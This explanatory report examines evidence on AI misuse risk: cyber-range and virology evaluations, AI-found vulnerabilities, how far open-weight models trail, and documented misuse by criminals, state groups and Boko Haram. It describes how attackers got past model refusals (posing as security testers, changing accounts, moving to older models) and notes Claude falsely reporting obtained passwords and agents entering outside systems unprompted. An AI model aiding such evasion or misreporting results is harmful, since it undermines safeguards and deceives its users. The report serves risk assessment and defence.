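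Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. These examples show that a model gives dangerous help, but without a comparison group they don't measure uplift. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post, argues that if the concern is human extinction, novices are the wrong people to study and help for experts matters more. OpenAI's 2024 study is the only one of these trials that tested AI's effect on experts, and the model it used is now very old.

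All the laboratory trials above used models from 2025 or earlier. Gupta and colleagues published their planning trial in July 2026 but did not name the model, so it is unclear how that model compares with this year's best. Delay is hard to avoid because a careful trial can take months to plan and run. By the time the Massachusetts results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer models.

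## Tests of what the models can do

Testing a model by itself is much quicker than running a trial with people, so developers and government institutes can test new models promptly, often before release. But these tests don't show what a person would do with the model's answers.

The simplest tests are sets of questions with agreed answers. In a simulated task, the model works on a computer through a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the machine and returns the results. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network where an attack takes many steps in sequence, and getting stuck on one can block the rest. Testers limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model can read and write, and they repeat each task because a model may succeed once and fail the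 next time.

A test score is only a proxy for harm. An attacker also has to get the model to cooperate, supply what the model can't (such as a laboratory or access to a network) and avoid being stopped. As in the earlier four-stage example, even a much higher score means little added danger if the test covers a stage that was already easy.

### Questions about viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with viruses. Experts wrote and reviewed its questions, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developer Reflection describes its first open-weight model.

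Even specialists find the test hard. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where novices with AI outscored them, experts averaged only about 22%.

The main criticism, which Reflection also makes, is that the test measures knowledge and not whether someone could carry out a biological attack from start to finish. A written question describes the problem clearly and includes the details needed to solve it, whereas a beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter. This difference may help explain why AI made no detectable difference to beginners' success in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

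The test is therefore better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that can't answer the test's questions is unlikely to be much use to a beginner with a failed experiment, so a low score is reassuring if the testers made a serious effort to get good answers. A high score means only that lack of knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it was, though it also counts against the claim that models merely repeat textbooks, because much of what the test covers is close to tacit knowledge.

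Biology tests can't become much more realistic, because a realistic test would involve making a dangerous pathogen. Computer security tests don't have this limit, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it.

### A 32-step attack

The UK's AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and that a run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

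Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

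When a task has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, independently of the others, it would finish 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish 72%. Real steps are not equally hard, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but the calculation helps explain how a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it often after a modest improvement.

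AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports tests of a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. These numbers are imprecise because there were so few runs. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap as large as the one between the earlier checkpoint's 3 successes and the newer one's 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of progress. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that control industrial machinery, although the earlier checkpoint had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems.

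The Last Ones is easier than a real network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Its builders also included a route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

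### A harder network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a range with stronger security and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design.

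Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
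|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | – |
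| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

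AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human guide could have improved them. But other features of the test made the task easier. A setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The range had automatic protection on its machines but nobody responding to alerts, and its builders had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The models can probably do at least this well in exercises like this one, but they might succeed less often against real companies.

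Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This matters for catastrophic misuse because an attacker who wants to do a lot of damage can look for weaker networks. The NCSC's overall view is in the title of its 2026 publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

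All these results came from models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, not what an ordinary customer can do.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI also has a larger set of short cyber tasks, which test single skills such as finding weaknesses in a website. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. AISI uses a model's success rate on these tasks to calculate the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

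In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend, and warned against treating the curve as a forecast. Leaving out any one earlier model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months instead of 4.7, so the trend before Mythos doesn't depend on one unusual result. The newest figures are much less certain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on those.

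Other researchers found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time for cyber tasks of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement makes the estimates more credible, but they are not fully independent, because Lyptus used METR's method and the studies tested some of the same models.

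None of these rates measures how fast the danger is growing. If a skilled attacker could already break into most companies in an hour, a model that can do a twelve-hour task adds little to the risk those companies face. It adds more to the risk for a well-protected supplier whose software thousands of companies use.

### Finding flaws in real software

The builders of The Last Ones knew where its flaws were, but real software has flaws that nobody has found. A model that finds one gives its user information that wasn't available anywhere.

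The best-documented example is the Firefox browser. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it, according to Anthropic, more than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

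That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to better techniques for steering them and filtering out worthless reports. A count of security bugs also does not show how many an attacker could have used. The effect seems to extend beyond Firefox. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale.

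Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) Software makers used to think they couldn't realistically eliminate such flaws, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without an enormous budget. If a model finds flaws cheaply, a maker can run it on its own code first and fix what it finds. Most of the flaws that an attacker could later find with an equally good model will then already be fixed.

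The argument is strongest for a company like Mozilla, which has skilled staff and can send updates to hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker for organisations that are slow to install updates, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Working out an attack from a fix used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do it unaided for about four in ten of the recent Firefox and Windows fixes it tried. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do the same for roughly $1,000 each with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

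The same ability may therefore make Firefox safer while increasing the danger to a hospital that updates its systems twice a year. The danger to the hospital matters more for catastrophic harm. NotPetya exploited systems that had not been updated, and when fixes come out faster, slow organisations have more of them left to install. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

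### Scores that are too low or too high

A test understates a model's ability if the testers don't draw out its best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. AISI limits each of its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the new ones can do. In the Lyptus study, a bigger token budget raised one model's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Attackers can buy more tokens too, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85.

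Refusals also lower scores unless the developer turns off the safeguards. A result may soon be out of date even if nobody releases a new model, as happened with the newer Mythos checkpoint.

A test is saturated when it is so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, despite the token limit. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the results could not show whether a model can manage 100-hour tasks or only 12-hour ones. Harder tests take time to build. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a range that takes five months to build has to challenge models about twice as capable as those available when the work began.

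Scores can also be too high. Leaked questions and unrealistically easy networks can cause this, and so can training on exercises that resemble the test. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Practice may well have given GLM-5.3 real skill, but someone who saw only the CyberGym score would have thought that an open-weight developer had overtaken the best proprietary models.

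These errors don't necessarily cancel out. A cyber range can understate what a well-funded attacker would get from a model while overstating how often the attack would work against a company with a good security team. In biology, testers can correct an understatement by trying harder, but they have no safe way to check for an overstatement.

### How far open-weight models trail

The tests also help estimate how long a developer's control over a proprietary model can delay misuse. That delay depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the proprietary model's capabilities.

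Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined measure of many abilities, according to Epoch AI. For cyber ability, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges.

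In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 lagged by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this may not mean that the gap has widened. AISI had warned, however, that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An open-weight developer thus reached that milestone less than four months after Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for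 the best American models, two of which had by then finished the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models managed for about half the flaws. The lag is therefore shorter if one successful attack in ten is enough to cause harm than if the attacker needs reliability.

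If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks only 36% to 55% as long as the leader's. Proprietary developers can therefore keep the most dangerous abilities out of general reach for as long as they stay ahead, even though each ability becomes available to everyone after about half a year.

After that, few safeguards remain. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, even when the institutes tested it through a hosted service. Price is not much of a barrier either. AISI estimates that a full run on its range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. Open-weight developers can hold back a model's weights, but Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for only two weeks.

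Suppose a new ability creates a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and the developer's controls stop 80% of this risk for the six months until an open-weight model catches up. By the earlier formula, the controls prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 billion, or $800 million in total. Any further benefit depends on what defenders do with the six months.

Six months is a long time for fixing a browser, given how much Mozilla fixed in one month, but it is probably too short for a power company with equipment that it can't easily update. The lag in biology may be different, since AISI says its cyber results do not carry over to other abilities. If it is also about six months, there would be very little time to develop a vaccine or set up checks on orders for dangerous materials.

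## Misuse seen in deployed models

Trials and tests show what people could do with a model, while records of real misuse show what some have tried and what damage followed. So far these records include many data thefts and some violence in which chatbots played a part, but no one has publicly traced a catastrophe to an AI model. The 2026 incidents in which developers' own AI agents entered outside organisations' systems were not misuse, because no person directed the agents to do it.

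### How misuse comes to light

The developer of a proprietary model is often the first to notice misuse because it can see what a suspicious account asked for and what the model did, which victims and the police usually can't. Anthropic used automated safeguards and staff investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

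A developer can't see what an attacker did outside its own service, such as with another company's model or a downloaded one. Some customers have agreements under which their conversations leave no record, and at least one reseller used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking. When an attacker uses a stolen access key, the requests appear to come from the key's owner.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases are the most notable ones and not typical. Claude appears in most of the cases below because Anthropic publishes a lot about misuse of its own models, so its frequent appearance is poor evidence that criminals prefer it.

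Investigators who examine a victim's network can establish what an attacker took, but they usually can't tell whether a model helped unless they also recover the attacker's prompts. They never hear about break-ins that victims miss or keep quiet. Court files sometimes quote a suspect's chats, but only after the police have identified someone, and a charge sheet gives only the prosecution's account. Researchers can interview members of armed groups whom no company or court could question, but the answers depend on memory and can't be checked against logs.

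### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described an extortion campaign run with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. The victims were 17 organisations in health care, emergency services, government and religion, according to CoinGeek. A criminal set the aim, and Claude helped break into networks, pick out damaging data and write the demands, which Anthropic said sometimes exceeded $500,000. Payments of $500,000 from all 17 victims would have totalled $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss in American state laws.

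The same announcement mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Such cases may be unusual. CoinGeek also reports that University of Cambridge researchers studied underground forums and found very little discussion of whether AI tools were useful for crime. Skilled programmers on the forums used coding assistants much as programmers elsewhere do. A study of forums can miss some misuse, however, because a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason not to discuss it.

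In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. According to Anthropic, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved a handful of important steps.

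Several outside security researchers doubted this account because Anthropic had published no technical traces they could check, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. A percentage of "the work" is also hard to interpret, because a model can send thousands of routine commands while a person makes the one important decision. Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to verify its results.

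The dispute matters less now because newer models have completed long simulated attacks by themselves in AISI's tests. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated now used the same method. This time it also published internet addresses and domain names that other companies can look for.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican federal and state agencies. Outsiders know details of the attack because the security firm Gambit Security recovered material from the attacker. According to Live Science, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure probably includes duplicates, companies and people who have died.

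SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers, and GPT-4.1 analysed the output. The attacker began by posing as a legitimate security tester. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gives an early count of more than 1,000 prompts to Claude over about a month. That is more than 30 a day, so a person was directing the attack throughout, even if the model ran most of the commands.

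The number of victims and the number of attackers remain uncertain. Early reports counted ten agencies and a financial institution. SC Media attributes the breach to a single hacker, while Live Science attributes it to a small group. If one person did it, the case is good evidence that a model can do the work of a team. It is weaker evidence that the breach would have been impossible without AI, since nobody knows how well the attacker could have done without the model or how well the agencies had protected themselves.

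The published figures give the number of records stolen but not the financial loss. The 195 million records would have to be worth a little over $5 each for the loss to reach $1 billion, and it is unclear whether copying a tax record counts as "loss of property" when the government still has the original. The wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* also mentions that part of the campaign involved a water utility and came near its industrial systems. If the attacker had disrupted the water supply, the number of stolen records would have been the wrong measure of the harm.

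### The cyber cases of 2026

The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report range from Russian spies to a lone political activist. The activist, a French speaker, worked for a month using only stolen access keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties, media outlets and their suppliers. The activist also used Claude to build a search engine that exposed people linked to a political movement.

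The suspected Russian group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware and, when they did, to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but this group could recover faster than before. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

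Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, reached the most victims at once. One affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data from about 200 of its customers. Another reached thousands of organisations through a different supplier. The attackers also claimed that they could control the current of car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

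Like NotPetya, the ShinyHunters attacks reached many organisations through shared software. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to search widely used network and security products for unknown flaws, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Attacks that exploited flaws in these products could also reach many organisations.

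None of these groups seems to have wanted to stop production, the other main source of the billion-dollar losses. Thieves want data they can sell or threaten to publish, and spies want to stay unnoticed. The limited damage therefore reflects their aims as well as their abilities. An attacker who wanted destruction might do more harm with the same access, although spreading through thousands of networks and disabling them takes further work that these cases didn't test.

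They also don't measure uplift. Anthropic uses the word for gains in speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group. Its claim that such campaigns once required many skilled people is a judgement by its investigators. Anthropic says the attackers relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. More automation let attackers pursue more victims, but it didn't reliably make each attack worse.

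The report includes one large example of deception that needed almost no technical skill. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026, and the studio charged the users for messages. Losses from 25,000 users would reach $1 billion only if they averaged $40,000 each, but a much smaller average would be enough if the studio kept finding new users for years.

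Attackers also want access to better models. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It did not reach that model, and the keys it stole came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic. The attempt shows that criminals are already trying to reach proprietary models through other people's accounts and privileged access, two of the routes described earlier.

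### Scientists who hid where they were

Anthropic's five biological cases are harder to classify, and without evidence of intent they are possible misuse at most. All involved working scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service, and most had links to a state programme or institution. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate or nefarious.

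In the first case, from May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the research, which would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later used models with looser safeguards for questions that Claude would refuse.

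In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on newer models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with two older, weaker models. Anthropic judged the help from these models to be mainly clerical. The safeguards seem to have reduced the help the researcher got without ending the project.

The other three went largely unhindered. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in roughly an hour. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the filters let it through. Two more researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The filters were meant to keep beginners away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

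All five cases fit poorly with threat models about novices, because the researchers had training and institutional support, and at least some had laboratories. For people like them, a model mostly saves time. That could still matter if a state were secretly developing a weapon, and Anthropic points out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme didn't know its purpose. But when the company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian work.

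Anthropic concluded that the cases do not show an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. It also concluded that filters cannot detect intent and that developers should offer advanced biological help only to vetted users. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told AsiaOne that it is uncomfortable for companies to make such value judgements without democratic oversight (*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

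### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The best evidence on violence comes from Nigeria. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. She had studied the group for almost a decade, and said in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that people rarely talk about this subject without a lot of trust.

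HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI before, during and after attacks. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek as tools they used. They said the group asked AI about explosives, captured equipment and tactics, and used it to review failed operations. One said the group's bombs had become more powerful. Another recalled sending 200 fighters on an operation in which 60 died, and said commanders had learned from AI to send smaller and better coordinated units.

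Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders to use AI models between 2023 and 2025, at one session with 30 to 50 people, and supplied laptops. Special units held the accounts and paid for the subscriptions. Ordinary fighters passed questions up the chain of command, which sent back answers. When a model refused to help, trained users tried to get around the refusal, asked their trainers or changed accounts. Few individual criminals would have this much support, and a safeguard that deters one curious person may do little against a group that shares methods and keeps trying.

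The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. The interviewees may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience or from their foreign trainers. It is also unclear how far their accounts apply to current models. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026.

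Even so, the study is a reason not to read too much into a lack of public evidence. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, citing video editing as one example. If the former members are right, training in Boko Haram's camps had started two years earlier.

Some interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction has acquired a CBRN weapon, according to ADF Magazine. In The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich says the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

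### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

A few individual attackers are also known to have used chatbots. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom guards caught at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. It gave him company and encouragement but no technical help. According to the police, a soldier who blew up a Tesla truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025, had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing the attack, in which only he died.

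A more serious case is the Delhi bombing of November 2025. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that Indian investigators allege a man linked to an al-Qaeda affiliate used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. No court has tested the allegation yet, and it's uncertain whether anything he learned from ChatGPT was used in the bomb that exploded.

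Followers of extremist groups regularly ask online how AI could help them plan attacks. According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a recent study suggests that about a third of chatbots might help if asked in the right way. Even if a chatbot answers, its advice might not work, or the person asking might not be able to carry it out.

### Why terrorism scholars expect gradual change

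Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote the paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". One reason is that most terrorist groups prefer cheap, dependable weapons, because a failed experiment can expose a network, waste scarce money and embarrass the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

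Groups with political aims also depend on supporters, whom a contagious pathogen could kill. CSIS notes that even the Islamic State had followers it would not have wanted to harm in large numbers. CSIS expects AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and everyday support, and to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It does not dismiss the risk of mass-casualty attacks, but sees more danger from cults and nihilistic individuals, who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose.

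Past alarms lend this view some support. In 2009, President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Al-Qaeda also spent years and considerable money researching chemical, biological and radiological weapons without showing a serious ability to use them, while other attackers killed people with knives and vehicles. Terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to livestreams, but have been much slower to adopt complicated weapons.

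Juelich found that AI was used in planning attacks as well as in propaganda, which seems to contradict the scholars. But her interviewees valued it for much the same reason that CSIS gives for groups' caution. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, according to the Washington Examiner. AI was making familiar weapons more dependable. The two accounts do differ on how fast such groups change and how much attention governments should pay.

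The preference for simple methods could also change. Groups avoid complicated weapons partly because they fail so often, and a model that made one more reliable would weaken that reason. The political reasons for restraint would remain, but CSIS makes an important exception for cults and nihilists. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had no constituency to protect.

### The cases against the thresholds

None of these cases is known to have crossed a severity threshold. The table uses the lower threshold, from the American state laws, and none of the cases comes close to OpenAI's higher one.

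| Case | Main role of AI | Main role of people | Known harm | Lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Intrusion, sorting data, writing demands | Set the aim | Data theft from 17 organisations | Not crossed |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Most of the intrusion work, according to Anthropic | Chose targets, approved key steps | A few successful break-ins | Not crossed |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | About 75% of remote commands, data analysis | Steered with over 1,000 prompts | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | No evidence that it was crossed |
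| Anthropic's cyber cases, 2026 | Intrusion, tool-building, search for flaws | Chose targets, reviewed results, sold data | Large data thefts | No evidence that it was crossed |
| Anthropic's biological cases, 2026 | Drafting, planning, design | Scientific research | None known | Not crossed |
| Boko Haram | Advice on weapons and tactics | Planned and carried out attacks | Deaths, with AI's share unknown | Definition does not cover it |
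| Delhi bombing, 2025 | Alleged advice on explosives | Carried out the attack | Deaths, with AI's share unknown | Definition does not cover it |

The last two rows show a gap in the definition. Boko Haram has killed more than 50 people in a single attack before, and a chatbot's advice may have contributed to a later one. The later attack still wouldn't count under California's law if people carried it out with conventional weapons. GNET (2026) similarly accuses AI companies of concentrating on CBRN, cyber and rogue-AI risks and giving too little weight to terrorists' use of AI.

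The law also excludes cyberattacks that a person meaningfully oversees. The Mexican attacker's steady prompting would probably count as oversight, so that breach might fall outside the definition even if the losses exceeded $1 billion. The most automated of the 2026 operations, which ran for hours or days with little supervision, come closer to the definition but did much less damage than it requires.

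### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since late 2022, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe with one. This is good evidence that access to a chatbot is not enough to turn an ordinary angry person into a mass killer. Boko Haram had more means than such a person, including money, training and paid accounts, and some of its members would have considered mass-casualty weapons. It still used AI for guns and bombs, which is reassuring about the models of 2023 to 2025.

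Few people who want to kill thousands may have seriously tried to do it with AI. If so, the lack of known catastrophes is weak evidence of how an attempt would go. The published cases are consistent with this, since none involves a person with a proven plan to use a biological weapon. But skilled people can hide their intentions, and developers don't publish every case, so the true number of attempts could be higher.

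Safeguards may also have worked. Anthropic's filter stopped the chikungunya application, and in the bird flu case its filters kept a researcher on weaker models. But Boko Haram's trained users got answers, and banned customers returned within days. Safeguards that fail against persistent people can still stop many others who give up, but nobody counts them. To tell whether safeguards worked or few people tried, outsiders would need to know how many people with harmful aims the safeguards blocked and what those people did next.

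People have also had little time to misuse the strongest models, and a biological attack might take years to prepare. Mythos Preview dates only from April 2026, and the public cannot use it. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period to August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

A short period without a mass-casualty attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the strongest models create a 0.25% or a 25% yearly chance of such an attack. After half a year without one, they should still put the probability of the higher figure at about 46%.

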